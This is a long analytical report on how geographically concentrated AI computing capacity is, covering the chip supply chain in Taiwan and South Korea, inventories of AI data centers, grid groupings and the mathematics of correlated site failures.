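# Geographic concentration of AI computing and the risk of losing it all at once

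## How AI depends on a few places

Artificial intelligence runs on specialized chips. A few companies make them, mostly in East Asia, and technology firms install them in large data centers that draw power from regional electricity grids. AI capacity means the computing power of those chips once installed, powered and usable, whether for training or running AI models. How much of it could one earthquake, storm, grid failure or attack remove, for how long, and what would it cost to keep enough in reserve? In March 2026, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third site in Bahrain. Six months later, Amazon said it could not restore access to the data customers had stored in Bahrain or in one part of its UAE network (Markovic 2026, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*).

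### From chip design to power supply

Large American companies do most chip design, the first stage of production. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) lists Nvidia as the leader, alongside AMD and Broadcom, while Google and Amazon design chips mainly for their own use. Design companies cluster where experienced chip engineers live. But design needs little machinery, and a company can copy its files to another continent overnight, so this stage is the least vulnerable to physical loss.

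A fab, the factory that makes chips on silicon wafers, cannot be moved quickly. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) does about 90 percent of the world's most advanced fabrication. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, puts Taiwan's share of leading-edge fabrication at 92 percent, but that figure comes from a 2021 source, and TSMC has since begun production in Arizona. Fabrication is concentrated mostly because of economies of scale. A leading-edge fab costs well over ten billion dollars and earns that back only if it runs nearly full, which favors a few huge plants. Experienced engineers and suppliers within an hour's drive then make it attractive to build new plants near existing ones.

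The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit close to it and feed it data quickly. Three firms, SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States, make essentially all of it. Advanced packaging then joins the processor and memory into one AI accelerator. TSMC places the two side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, because conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections between them (Epoch AI, *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*, 2026). TSMC also does about 90 percent of this packaging, much of it in Taiwan, near the fabs that supply the wafers.

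Akimitsu scores each stage on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which squares every firm's market share, adds the squares and multiplies by 10,000. A monopoly scores 10,000 and four equal firms score 2,500. Cloud computing scores 1,410, high-bandwidth memory 4,174 and advanced packaging 8,100. The machines that print the finest chip patterns score 10,000 because only the Dutch company ASML makes them. The index is at best a rough guide to the risk of physical loss, since it counts owners and not sites. A monopolist with plants on three continents scores 10,000 and three equal rivals in one industrial park score 3,333, but a single earthquake could stop all production only in the industrial park.

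Contract manufacturers, most of them Taiwanese, mount the accelerators on boards and the boards in server racks. The largest, Foxconn, has roughly 40 percent of the AI server market, according to TVBS News. Assembly has proved easier to relocate than any earlier step in the supply chain. Taipei Times (2026) lists Taiwanese firms' production sites in Taiwan, China, the United States, Southeast Asia and Mexico. Mexico, where plants are close to American customers, supplied nearly 40 percent of US server imports in the second quarter of 2026, according to Mexico News Daily's *Mexico moves past Taiwan as the top AI server exporter*. But design and technical integration have stayed in Asia, so plants in Ciudad Juárez still depend on Taiwanese processors and Korean memory.

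The racks then go into a data center. Northern Virginia is the largest market for data centers of all kinds, and *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), a study by the state legislature's audit commission, JLARC, explains why. Early data-processing firms wanted to be near their federal customers. An internet exchange point brought telecommunications companies in the 1990s, and cheap, reliable power and open land brought more data centers. The cluster itself then became an advantage, because neighboring sites could exchange data faster and local builders and electricians had learned the trade. The Richmond Fed, the regional arm of the US central bank, describes the same feedback loop with fiber-optic cable, in which more cable cut delays, shorter delays attracted firms, and the new firms justified more cable. Virginia also helped attract data centers by widening its sales tax exemption for their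 equipment in 2010, after losing an Apple project to North Carolina. By JLARC's figures, the exemption saved the industry $928 million in fiscal year 2023.

JLARC notes that training a large language model does not depend on short delays, so the work can be done far from established data center markets. Still, *Key questions on energy and AI*, by Kauf (2026) of the International Energy Agency (IEA), reports that 19 of the 21 large AI data centers under construction in the United States are within 65 km of a city of at least 100,000 people. Being near a city of that size is weak evidence of being in an established market. Abilene, Texas, is large enough to qualify, and it was not considered a data center market ten years ago.

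The last dependency is the power supply, which otherwise separate data centers can share. A conventional data center draws perhaps 10 to 25 megawatts and an AI-focused one 100 or more. IEA's *Understanding the energy-AI nexus* puts data centers' share of electricity use at 25 percent in Virginia and about 20 percent in Ireland. Developers go where power lines and generating plants already exist because new ones take years. Akimitsu cites a typical wait of about five years to connect a new American generator and four to eight years to build new transmission. Competing companies can therefore end up depending on the same few power lines.

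### Losing a data center and losing a fab

A fire that destroys a data center reduces AI capacity immediately. If a chip fab shuts down, the chips already installed keep running, and the shutdown reduces only the future supply.

How soon a disruption would cut off the supply of new AI accelerators depends on which stage of production it stops. Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers make the processor about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships and package it about 8 weeks before. If a fab stopped, new accelerators would therefore keep shipping for about four months. If a packaging plant stopped, they would keep shipping for about two months, or less if the same event ruined the work in progress.

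Once new chips stop arriving, AI computing capacity quickly falls below its expected level, because the installed stock has been growing so fast. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports, based on satellite tracking, that the capacity of AI-focused data centers more than tripled in 18 months. If capacity would otherwise have kept tripling at that rate, *d* months without new chips would leave it below its expected level by a fraction of 1 − 3^(−*d*/18). The shortfall would be 31 percent after six months and 52 percent after a year, even if every existing chip kept working. This rough estimate assumes that no other supplier fills any of the gap, and it ignores operators' option of keeping old chips longer. By comparison, the 86 sites covered by Epoch AI's *AI data centers* project held an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI computing power in September 2026,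 an average of about half a percent each. Many data centers would have to fail together to cause as large a shortfall as six months without new chips, although their failure would reduce capacity immediately, while the effect of losing the fab would be delayed.

The two losses also compound. Rebuilding a destroyed data center requires new accelerators, which need high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that all three makers of this memory had effectively sold out, with the shortage likely to last through 2027. During such a shortage, replacing one operator's chips leaves fewer for others.

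### Training, serving and critical capacity

The harm also depends on what the lost chips were doing. During a training run, the operator regularly saves a checkpoint, a file that holds the model's parameters and the state of the training process. If the power fails, the operator loses the work done since the last checkpoint and can resume from there, on the same chips or on others. If the site is destroyed, the operator can resume only with a copy of the checkpoint stored elsewhere and another large enough block of connected chips. A company that has lost its biggest campus may not have such a block, and the run could stall for months, though for the public this would mostly mean a delay.

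Serving users, which engineers call inference, tolerates interruptions less well because requests arrive around the clock and many answers are worthless an hour late. The Gulf strikes disrupted ordinary cloud services in a similar way, with outages at banks, payment platforms and the ride-hailing app Careem, according to *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026). Inference is also now the larger part of AI's work. The IEA's 2026 report, as quoted in currentclimatedp's newsletter piece *The IEA Weighs in*, finds that the balance of AI's energy use has "shifted decisively from training to inference".

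Critical AI capacity is the part of this serving capacity whose loss would harm people within hours or days. Losing a service that drafts marketing copy for a week would cause irritation at most. A service that reads emergency scans overnight is critical only if the hospital has no radiologist on call to take over. The size of critical capacity is a guess for now, because estimating it would require data on fallbacks as well as on AI use, and even the use is poorly known. The IEA says there are no comprehensive statistics on how often or how deeply people use AI. It can cite only model providers' own reports that active users tripled and revenue grew fivefold within a year, and neither figure separates critical uses from the rest.

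### Regions, zones and spare capacity

Cloud companies have long planned for the loss of a building. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, groups its data centers into regions, each covering one metropolitan area or small country. Every region has at least three availability zones. A zone is one or more data centers with their own power and cooling. According to AWS's *Regions and Availability Zones*, the zones in a region are many kilometers apart but within 100 km of each other.

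The upper limit exists because many databases use synchronous replication, which means that they confirm a change only after a second site has stored it. Light in optical fiber takes about a millisecond to travel 100 km and back, and a longer trip would slow every transaction. AWS's *Availability Zones* lists the disasters that the design should keep from hitting two zones at once, including utility power failures, earthquakes, fires, tornadoes and floods. The separation is generous for a fire or a tornado, but a major earthquake or a regional blackout can have a hazard footprint, the area that a single event damages or cuts off, wider than 100 km. Distance on this scale therefore gives only partial protection from correlated failure, in which several sites fail together from one shared cause. Christian also notes that some Microsoft cloud regions have no zones at all.

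Failover means moving work from a failed site to a working one. Information technology professor Mike Chapple explains in SecurityWeek's *Iranian Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Highlight Industry’s Vulnerability to Physical Disasters* that data centers within a zone pass work among themselves every day, usually without users noticing. He adds that problems arise when several fail and the rest lack the capacity to take over all the work. Laws can also prevent failover. According to Christian, some banks and government agencies in the Gulf had working data centers available abroad but no legal right to send their data there.

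A service can fail over to another site only if that site already has room for it. Redundancy means keeping spare capacity, duplicate sites or stocks so that a loss does not become a shortage. To survive the loss of *k* out of *N* equal sites, an operator needs at least *N*/(*N* − *k*) times the capacity in use. With three zones, surviving the loss of one takes 1.5 times the working capacity. Surviving the loss of two, as happened when the strikes knocked out two of the UAE's three zones, takes three times. That much idle equipment is hard to afford with ordinary servers and far harder with AI accelerators, which buyers are already queuing for. Power supplies need spare capacity too. The IEA calculates that a data center relying on its own gas-fired generators must build 30 to 70 percent more generation than it needs.

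Whether the spending makes sense depends on the risk, which risk analysts break down into hazard, exposure and vulnerability. Hazard is the damaging event, including how often it occurs and how severe it is. Exposure is whatever the event could hit, and vulnerability is how badly those things would suffer. For a long blackout in Northern Virginia, the hazard is the blackout and its yearly odds. The exposure is the data centers on that grid, which account for most of the roughly 5,050 megawatts that JLARC counted across the state. Their vulnerability depends on their batteries and backup generators, which *Energy demand from AI*, an IEA report, describes as rarely used but necessary. Most operators told JLARC that they had no more than two minor outages per site in two years, nearly all of which ended within hours. Diesel generators can easily cover outages that short, but they are much less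 certain to last through a week-long blackout, when every data center in the county would be seeking fuel from the same suppliers.

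## Inventories of AI data centers, power supply and chip plants

Estimating how much computing capacity a blackout or an earthquake would disable requires a list of where the chips are, but operators publish only part of this information. Epoch AI publishes the most detailed open list. In late November 2026 it covered 99 AI data centers with a combined 15.7 gigawatts (GW) of IT power, the electrical capacity that serves the computing hardware. Cooling and other equipment raise the total to 20.4 GW. Average consumption is typically 60 to 80 percent of capacity because of idle time and maintenance.

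### How Epoch AI finds and measures a site

Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a search for AI data centers that begins with company announcements, news reports and social media posts. The researchers find some sites by accident. They came across Amazon and Microsoft sites, for example, while looking nearby for part of Meta's Prometheus campus in New Albany, Ohio. In satellite images, they tell an AI data center from a warehouse by its combination of rows of cooling units with fans, rows of diesel generators, and an electrical substation. They get more details from local permits. Diesel exhaust requires an air quality permit, and the application usually gives the number of generators and the power of each.

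Cooling equipment is the main clue to a site's size, since almost all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. Epoch AI fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to estimate a unit's capacity from the number and size of its fans. One Google building in Omaha has seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each, which the model converts to 210.5 megawatts (MW) of cooling. The cooling water flow given in a permit for the building implies almost exactly the same figure.

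Epoch AI then converts cooling to IT power. It divides the IT power by the power that each chip and its share of the server and network draw, which gives the number of chips. If it does not know which chips a site holds, it infers them from what the owner was buying at the time. It then multiplies the number of chips by their rated speed and expresses the result in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is 1.979 × 10^15 eight-bit operations per second, the rated peak of a single Nvidia H100. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*, another 100,800 of Nvidia's newer B300 chips began operating at the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, on November 1. They added 206 MW and 255,000 H100-equivalents, or about 2 kilowatts and 2.5 H100-equivalents per chip.

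Satellite images also help show whether a finished building is running. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), the record of a Chinese site, dates the start of operations at one building partly from the colored smear that spinning fans leave in an image. At Alibaba's site in Zhangbei, snow in the fan openings in December 2025 suggested that some cooling units were still off.

According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), about 80 percent of the power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Six sources gave estimates between 139 and 190 MW for each building at Abilene. But Epoch AI once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size.

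Estimates of computing power are less certain than estimates of electrical power because they also depend on the type of chip. On November 6, Epoch AI cut its estimate for a Huawei site in Wuhu from 97,000 to 53,000 H100-equivalents after revising the mix of chips, while its estimate of the site's electrical power barely changed. The estimate for the Zhangbei site fell from 130,000 H100-equivalents in a June table to 32,000 by September.

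### What the inventory misses

As of December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its inventory covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 30 to 79 percent. Coverage was up from 44 percent in September and 26 percent at the end of March. An earlier inventory, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), listed more than 500 systems but captured only 10 to 20 percent. Much of the apparent growth in such lists therefore comes from better searching.

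The gaps in Epoch AI's data are systematic. It mostly leaves out data centers that opened before 2024 and, in the United States, those planned for less than about 100 MW. Amazon's standard buildings are hard to measure even when researchers find them, because one can house tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips without any obvious cooling fans outside. Only three of the 86 sites in September were Chinese. Globaia's *The Build-out*, a visualization of the Epoch AI data, attributes this to the limits of open sources. Even a well-measured site may have unknown tenants, because AI companies often keep their rental arrangements secret.

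Backup generators traditionally matched a data center's peak demand, so analysts could infer the size of a site from its generator permits. Epoch AI now finds that backup capacity is sometimes much lower than peak demand, increasingly so at the largest AI data centers. Operators may reasonably decide that a training run can stop during a blackout, but the biggest sites may then lose more of their capacity than the conventional data centers described above. An inventory that lists only IT power does not show how much they would lose.

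### The largest sites and their share of the world

Calculating each site's share of AI computing requires a world total, which Epoch AI estimates from chip sales. Its *AI Chip Sales* combines company accounts with analysts' estimates and press reports, and most of its figures for particular chips have confidence intervals spanning a factor of about two. It counts delivered chips, some of which do not yet have a data center to run in. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), buyers had received about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and roughly 16 million of these were running.

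The inventory also allows a more recent estimate of the world total. When Globaia (2026) copied the data on September 4, the 86 sites held 13.9 million H100-equivalents. If that was 44 percent of the world's capacity, the total was about 32 million. A November headline in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the growth of computing capacity at 2.6-fold a year, which would bring the total to about 40 million by early December. Applying the same growth rate to the 16 million running at the end of 2025 gives 38 million. The two estimates are close, but both use the same sales data.

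The table uses 40 million as the world total.

| Site | Owner of the chips | H100-equivalents | IT power | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 1,475,000 | 1,246 MW | 3.7% |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 1,019,000 | 824 MW | 2.5% |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 818,000 | 1,037 MW | 2.0% |
| Prometheus, New Albany, Ohio | Meta | 770,000 | 676 MW | 1.9% |
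| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | 769,000 | 636 MW | 1.9% |

Together the five hold about 12 percent of the world's AI capacity, though Epoch AI's confidence interval for its coverage implies a range of about 8 to 21 percent. The ranking also depends on whether sites are compared by electricity use or computing power. New Carlisle uses more electricity than Abilene but has less computing power, because Amazon's Trainium chips do less work per watt than the newest Nvidia chips. The figures also date quickly. A slightly older version of the same page listed Colossus 2 at only 1,112,000 H100-equivalents.

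The largest AI data center site has grown at roughly the same pace as the world's stock of AI computing power, which tripled in 2025. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing power at a single site has grown about 3.3-fold a year since August 2024, doubling every seven months. That trend rests on only ten record-setting observations. When Epoch AI added random errors to the data in 1,000 simulations, most of the growth rates fell between 2.3-fold and 5.1-fold a year. The record for electric power at a single site has doubled more slowly, every ten months, because each generation of chips does more computing per watt.

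The largest site's share of the world's running capacity has not changed much. New Carlisle, the largest site at the end of 2025, had about 3 percent, and Colossus 2 now has a little under 4 percent, a difference well within the margin of error. The share may soon fall, because the world total keeps rising and Epoch AI in June expected no site meaningfully larger than Colossus 2 before the second half of 2027. Epoch AI reports that the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023.

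A single AI company's computing power can be much more concentrated than the world's. At the end of 2025, xAI, now part of SpaceX, had an estimated 600,000 to 700,000 H100-equivalents, about 550,000 of them in its two Memphis data centers, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2. Anthropic had a million or more, with roughly 500,000 at New Carlisle. A tornado that knocked out New Carlisle at that time would have removed 3 percent of the world's AI capacity and up to half of Anthropic's. Anthropic has since spread its computing across more sites, partly by renting all of Colossus 1 and some of Colossus 2, so a disaster in Memphis would now affect both companies. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 percent of AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. Each of the five has many sites, though, so their combined share is more relevant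 to market power than to the risk of physical loss.

### Counting sites, clusters and grids

A single data center's share of total capacity understates the risk from any event that covers more ground than one campus. Epoch AI counts nearby buildings as one data center only if they share an owner or operator, and its rule of thumb for "nearby" is less than 10 km apart. In New Albany, Meta's main site is across Beech Road from one of Google's, according to *Meta's Prometheus and Google's Central Ohio AI Cluster*. They count as two data centers, although a single tornado could hit both.

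The effective number of sites lets us compare different ways of grouping. It is 1/Σ*s*², where *s* is each site's share of the total. Ten equal sites give 10. Two sites with 90 and 10 percent give 1/(0.81 + 0.01), or 1.2, which is close to 1 because losing the larger site would be almost as bad as losing everything. The effective number equals 10,000 divided by the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, applied here to places instead of companies.

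In Epoch AI's June 2026 table of computing power by site, 39 sites had working chips as of June 11, with a combined capacity of 7.7 million H100-equivalents. These figures exclude a test row that duplicates Google's Omaha site. Prometheus was the largest site, with 760,000 H100-equivalents, or 9.9 percent of the total. The squares of the sites' shares add up to 0.046, so the effective number of sites is about 22.

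Grouping sites within about 100 km of each other reduces the count to 13. Prometheus and three Google sites around Columbus form the largest cluster, with 1.28 million H100-equivalents, or 17 percent of the total. The two Colossus sites in Memphis make up another 11 percent, and Google's sites around Omaha, Council Bluffs and Lincoln make up 7 percent. Some analysts already group nearby sites. *Data Centers 2026* cites a ranking by the research firm SemiAnalysis that puts Google's Omaha and Columbus clusters in the top two places. Epoch AI lists the campuses separately, so they rank much lower.

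The next step is to group the sites by grid operator, the organization that balances electricity supply and demand across a region. The table does not name the operator for each site, so the grouping here follows the service areas of the local utilities. Prometheus is in AEP Ohio's service area and New Carlisle is in Indiana Michigan Power's. Both utilities belong to American Electric Power and are part of PJM, which runs the grid across all or part of 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois, so the two sites share a grid operator even though they are about 360 km apart. PJM has 26 percent of the total, made up of these two sites, Google's Ohio sites and one in Virginia. MISO, which covers much of the Midwest and part of the South, has 17 percent, and ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, has 14 percent. Grouping by grid operator lowers the effective number to 7.

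| Unit | Largest unit | Its share | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site | Meta Prometheus | 10% | 22 |
| Cluster within about 100 km | Central Ohio | 17% | 13 |
| Grid operator | PJM | 26% | 7 |
| Synchronized grid | Eastern Interconnection | 70% | 2 |

The last row groups the sites by synchronized grid, a network in which all generators turn in step. The Eastern Interconnection stretches from the Atlantic to the Great Plains and includes all of PJM and MISO. It has never blacked out entirely, so an effective number of 2 is the extreme case. A grid operator's area is also far larger than most blackouts, and some sites have their own generation, such as the gas turbines visible in satellite images of Abilene. The calculation measures how much capacity shares a possible cause of failure but doesn't estimate how likely that failure is.

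The site figure of 22 depends heavily on which data centers the inventory covers. Epoch AI has since added dozens of sites, most of them smaller than the largest ones. Given the late-November sizes of the five largest, the effective number for all 99 sites could be as high as 48 if the other 94 were the same size. If everything that Epoch AI has missed were in tiny, scattered data centers, the effective number for the whole world would exceed 200. Adding missing sites would change the grid figure much less, because small American data centers connect to the same few grids as large ones. The grid figure might even fall, since many of the older data centers outside the inventory are in Virginia, on PJM's grid.

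### Northern Virginia and Texas

AI data centers are distributed differently from data centers in general. Epoch AI lists 15 sites in Texas, 7 each in Ohio and Virginia, and 4 each in Nebraska and Iowa. Among data centers of all kinds, Northern Virginia leads in both floor space and power, with 13 percent of the world's reported capacity by JLARC's count. But only one Virginia site in the June table had working AI chips, and it held less than 1 percent of the computing power.

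The number of sites can also be a poor guide to computing power. In June, Texas had more sites than Ohio, but Ohio had more computing power, with 1.28 million H100-equivalents to Texas's 1.06 million. The Abilene site has since doubled in size, which has probably put Texas ahead in computing power.

Texas has had more land and power to offer than Virginia, which explains part of the contrast between them, but Epoch AI's rules also exaggerate it. Most of Northern Virginia's buildings were built before 2024, many house several tenants, and a company can install AI chips in a rented hall without changing anything visible from above. Epoch AI knows of one such case in Atlanta, where xAI runs about 12,000 Nvidia chips in part of a shared building. It learned the number only because xAI's affiliate had applied for a local tax break and the documents reached the press. Virginia may have dozens of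 similar halls, so its share of AI capacity is uncertain, but almost certainly higher than the list shows.

No published measurement seems to support the popular claim that 70 percent of the world's internet traffic passes through Virginia, though economic development officials in Loudoun County, the center of the cluster, have repeated it for years. The figure probably comes from MAE-East, an exchange point near Washington where early internet providers connected their networks. In the mid-1990s there were few such exchange points, and by common estimates about half of all internet traffic crossed this one.

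The claim does not hold now, even if it was true then. Video makes up most internet traffic, and the large video services keep copies of popular files on servers inside or close to their viewers' internet providers, so a film watched in Jakarta usually comes from a server nearby. More than half of all internet users live in Asia, and it would make sense to route very little of what they watch through Virginia. Traffic is also a poor guide to AI capacity. An hour of video takes up gigabytes but needs almost no computing to send, while a chatbot's answer may need a great deal of computing to produce a few kilobytes of text.

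### Where the chips come from

The chip supply chain is far more concentrated than the data centers. TSMC makes its most advanced chips in four places along Taiwan's west coast. Hsinchu in the north and Kaohsiung in the south make the newest generation, called 2-nanometer, which entered volume production in late 2025. These names mark successive generations and no longer measure any part of the chip. Taichung, between those two cities, mainly makes the older 7-nanometer generation. Tainan, just north of Kaohsiung, makes the 5- and 3-nanometer generations in a complex called Fab 18.

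Tainan currently matters most for AI. Nvidia's H100 and its Blackwell successors, including the B300, use TSMC's 5-nanometer family of processes, and its new Rubin chips use the 3-nanometer family. The two process families brought in about 60 percent of TSMC's wafer revenue in 2025, according to the company's results, although that includes processors for phones and other devices. TSMC does not publish output by site, so any exact share for Hsinchu, Taichung or Tainan in 2026 is an analyst's guess. Under the 100 km rule, the four places form two clusters, Hsinchu with Taichung and Tainan with Kaohsiung.

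The main alternative is TSMC's site in Phoenix, Arizona. It began volume production in late 2024 with a refined version of the 5-nanometer process, and in October 2025 TSMC and Nvidia presented the first Blackwell wafer made there. At the start of 2026, a second Phoenix fab, for 3-nanometer chips, was on course to open in 2027. TSMC says Arizona will eventually have about 30 percent of its capacity for 2-nanometer and later chips, but this plan depends on fabs that are years from completion. Its plants in Kumamoto, Japan, and Dresden, Germany, are for older generations of chips and could not replace Tainan. Phoenix does not yet provide an independent supply of finished accelerators either, since its early Blackwell wafers had to go to Taiwan for packaging.

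TSMC's packaging plants lie along the same coast as its fabs, at Longtan, Zhunan, Taichung, Chiayi and Tainan. The evidence that TSMC dominates packaging is weaker than it looks, because Akimitsu's index of 8,100 for this stage is just the square of TSMC's estimated 90 percent share, not separate evidence for it. Still, a loss at this stage may hurt soonest. Packaging and high-bandwidth memory, rather than the processors themselves, limited the output of AI chips in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. With packaging already a bottleneck, losing a plant would directly reduce the number of finished accelerators, while a stage with spare capacity could absorb some of the damage.

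For high-bandwidth memory, the market research firm Counterpoint estimated revenue shares of 57 percent for SK Hynix, 22 percent for Samsung and 21 percent for Micron in the third quarter of 2025. Those shares give the concentration index of 4,174 that Akimitsu reports, equivalent to 2.4 equal companies. Production is more concentrated by location than by company. SK Hynix makes this memory in Icheon and Cheongju, and Samsung makes it in Hwaseong, Pyeongtaek and Cheonan. All five cities are south of Seoul and within about 100 km of each other. If the two companies' combined 79 percent comes from that area and Micron's 21 percent from a single place elsewhere, the effective number of clusters is 1.5. Micron divides the work between Hiroshima in Japan and Taichung in Taiwan, but this hardly changes the result. Taichung therefore has plants at three stages of the chain, with a fab, a packaging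 plant and a memory plant.

China is building a separate supply chain, but it could not fill a gap of this size for years. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026, and that the ratio will fall to 11 by 2028 as Chinese production increases. Huawei is also still limited to roughly 5- to 7-nanometer-class processes.

| Stage | Share | Basis |
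|---|---|---|
| Most advanced fabrication | TSMC, about 90% | Epoch AI estimate |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, about 90% | Epoch AI estimate |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix 57%, Samsung 22%, Micron 21% | Counterpoint estimate of revenue, 2025 |
| Machines for the finest chip patterns | ASML, 100% | Known fact: no other company sells them |

ASML assembles these machines, which print with extreme ultraviolet light, in Veldhoven in the Netherlands. It also has sole suppliers, including Zeiss, which makes the mirrors in southern Germany, and Trumpf, which makes the lasers near Stuttgart. Losing any of these plants would reduce chip production only slowly, because the machines already installed in Taiwan, South Korea and Arizona would keep printing chips until spare parts ran out. The loss would mainly prevent new fabs from opening, including any meant to replace a fab destroyed by an earthquake.

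A shortage of materials can stop production sooner. The Japanese food company Ajinomoto, for instance, makes nearly all of the insulating film used in the base layer beneath high-end processors, and packaging plants use up film with every chip. If the supply stopped, they could continue only until their stocks ran out, and companies rarely disclose how much they hold.

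## The probability that several sites fail together

Concentrating AI capacity in a few places raises the chance of losing a very large share of it at once. But if every site has the same yearly chance of failing, the expected yearly loss is the same whether the sites share one valley or lie on five continents.

### Average losses and extreme losses

Let site *i* hold a share *sᵢ* of all capacity, and let *Xᵢ* be 1 if it fails this year and 0 if it does not. Every site fails with probability *p*. Then:

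expected share lost = E(Σ *sᵢXᵢ*) = Σ *sᵢ* E(*Xᵢ*)

= *p* Σ *sᵢ* = *p*, because the shares add up to 1.

The first line holds even for sites that always fail together, since the average of a sum is always the sum of the averages. Take ten equal sites with a 1 percent yearly chance of failure. If they stand side by side and share every hazard, everything fails one year in a hundred. If they fail independently, roughly one year in ten brings the loss of a single site, and losing all ten is practically impossible. Both arrangements lose 1 percent a year on average. (Moving sites off a fault line is a different matter, because it lowers *p* itself.)

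The effective number of sites, which came to 22 for Epoch AI's June table, describes this spread only if failures are independent. If every pair of sites instead has a correlation ρ (0 for independent failures, 1 for sites that always fail together), the yearly loss varies as much as it would with 1/(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*N*) independent sites, where *N* is the original effective number. A correlation of 0.1 reduces the effective number from 22 to 7, and even a million sites would be equivalent to no more than 10 independent ones.

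The effect of clustering depends on how harm grows with the share of chips lost. If losing twice as many chips does exactly twice the harm, clustering does not increase the harm on average. Usually, though, some slack absorbs small losses. Suppose the users of those ten sites can manage without two of them but not without three. They would face a shortage one year in 100 if the sites are side by side and fail together, compared with about one year in 8,800 if the sites fail independently.

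Spreading a training run across sites can also make interruptions more frequent. A run that needs all ten sites at once stops when any one of them fails. The chance of that each year is 9.6 percent if the sites fail independently and 1 percent if they share every hazard. The operator can usually drop the failed site and resume from a checkpoint, so these interruptions are milder than losing all ten sites.

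### The beta factor

If *k* sites fail independently, each with probability *p* in a given year, the chance that all of them fail in the same year is *p* to the power *k*. For three sites at 1 percent, that is one in a million. The chance that all three are down at the same moment is even lower. If each outage lasts a week, all three outages overlap in only about one in 900 of the years in which all three sites fail, so the annual chance is close to one in a billion.

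Reliability engineers distrust numbers like these, because redundant parts often fail from a shared cause. Their simplest correction is the beta factor, which Lagos and Ávila (2026), in *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure*, describe as still the default in standards such as IEC 61508, which covers electronic safety systems. It assumes that a fraction β of each part's failures come from events that hit every part in the group. The chance that all *k* sites fail is then roughly

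β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)^*k*

With *p* = 1 percent, *k* = 3 and β = 10 percent, the first term is 0.001 and the second is 0.0000007. The chance of losing all three sites is about 1 in 1,000, a thousand times what it would be if they failed independently.

| Sites | Independent | β = 1% | β = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 5,050 | 1 in 925 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 9,900 | 1 in 1,000 |
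| 5 | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

If β is 10 percent, a second site cuts the risk of total loss by a factor of nine, but a third cuts the remaining risk by only 7 percent. After that, an operator gains more by removing a shared cause of failure than by building another site exposed to it.

Lagos and Ávila give 1 to 10 percent as the usual range of β for well-designed redundant equipment, with higher values for parts that share their surroundings, design or maintenance. Engineers often estimate β with a checklist. The one in *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures in High Safety-significant Safety-related Digital Instrumentation* (2022), a study of nuclear plant controls, has eight categories that an assessor grades from A (worst) to E (best). Each grade carries points, and dividing the total by 51,000 gives β, which ranges from 0.001 for all Es to 0.3 for all As.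 No comparable checklist seems to exist for AI data centers hundreds of kilometers apart.

The all-or-nothing assumption, that a common cause hits every site, is also crude. Lagos and Ávila compared it with alternatives, including a model in which each shock strikes every working part separately with a fixed probability. They tuned all the models to the same β for any pair of parts, so data on pairs could not show which was right. In a system of 30 parts with a β of 20 percent, the first failure takes down 1.2 parts on average in the all-or-nothing model and 6 in the model with separate strikes. But total loss from a single shock is far more likely in the all-or-nothing model. By their formulas, such a shock arrives once in five average part lifetimes, while in the other model a single shock essentially never strikes all 30 parts. How often two data centers fail together therefore reveals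 very little about how often thirty would.

### Evidence from storage systems

Assuming that failures are independent can greatly overstate how much an extra copy protects data. In *Availability in Globally Distributed Storage Systems*, Ford, Labelle and colleagues at Google tracked tens of storage clusters, each with 1,000 to 7,000 machines, for a year. They found that 37 percent of machine failures came in bursts, with each failure within two minutes of the next. They also calculated how long a piece of data would last, on average, before every copy became unavailable. Adding a third copy would have extended that time about 2,700-fold if failures had been independent, but only 46-fold with the bursts they observed.

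Ford and colleagues calculated that keeping two copies of data in each of two data centers would make the data last 77 times as long as keeping four copies in one, even if recovery between the two centers took a day. But they assumed that separate data centers fail independently, with no shared power plant or network link, so the result is not evidence that distance makes them independent.

*Subtleties in Tolerating Correlated Failures in Wide-area Storage Systems* (Nath, Yu and colleagues, 2006) studied widely separated machines. One of its records covered PlanetLab, a research network with an average of 277 machines. In the first half of 2004, PlanetLab had four events in which more than 35 machines failed within minutes. The large failures that the researchers could explain came from causes such as software bugs, overload and attacks over the network, which can affect machines however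 far apart they are. The largest 1 percent of failures caused most of the loss of availability and were also the hardest to predict from past patterns.

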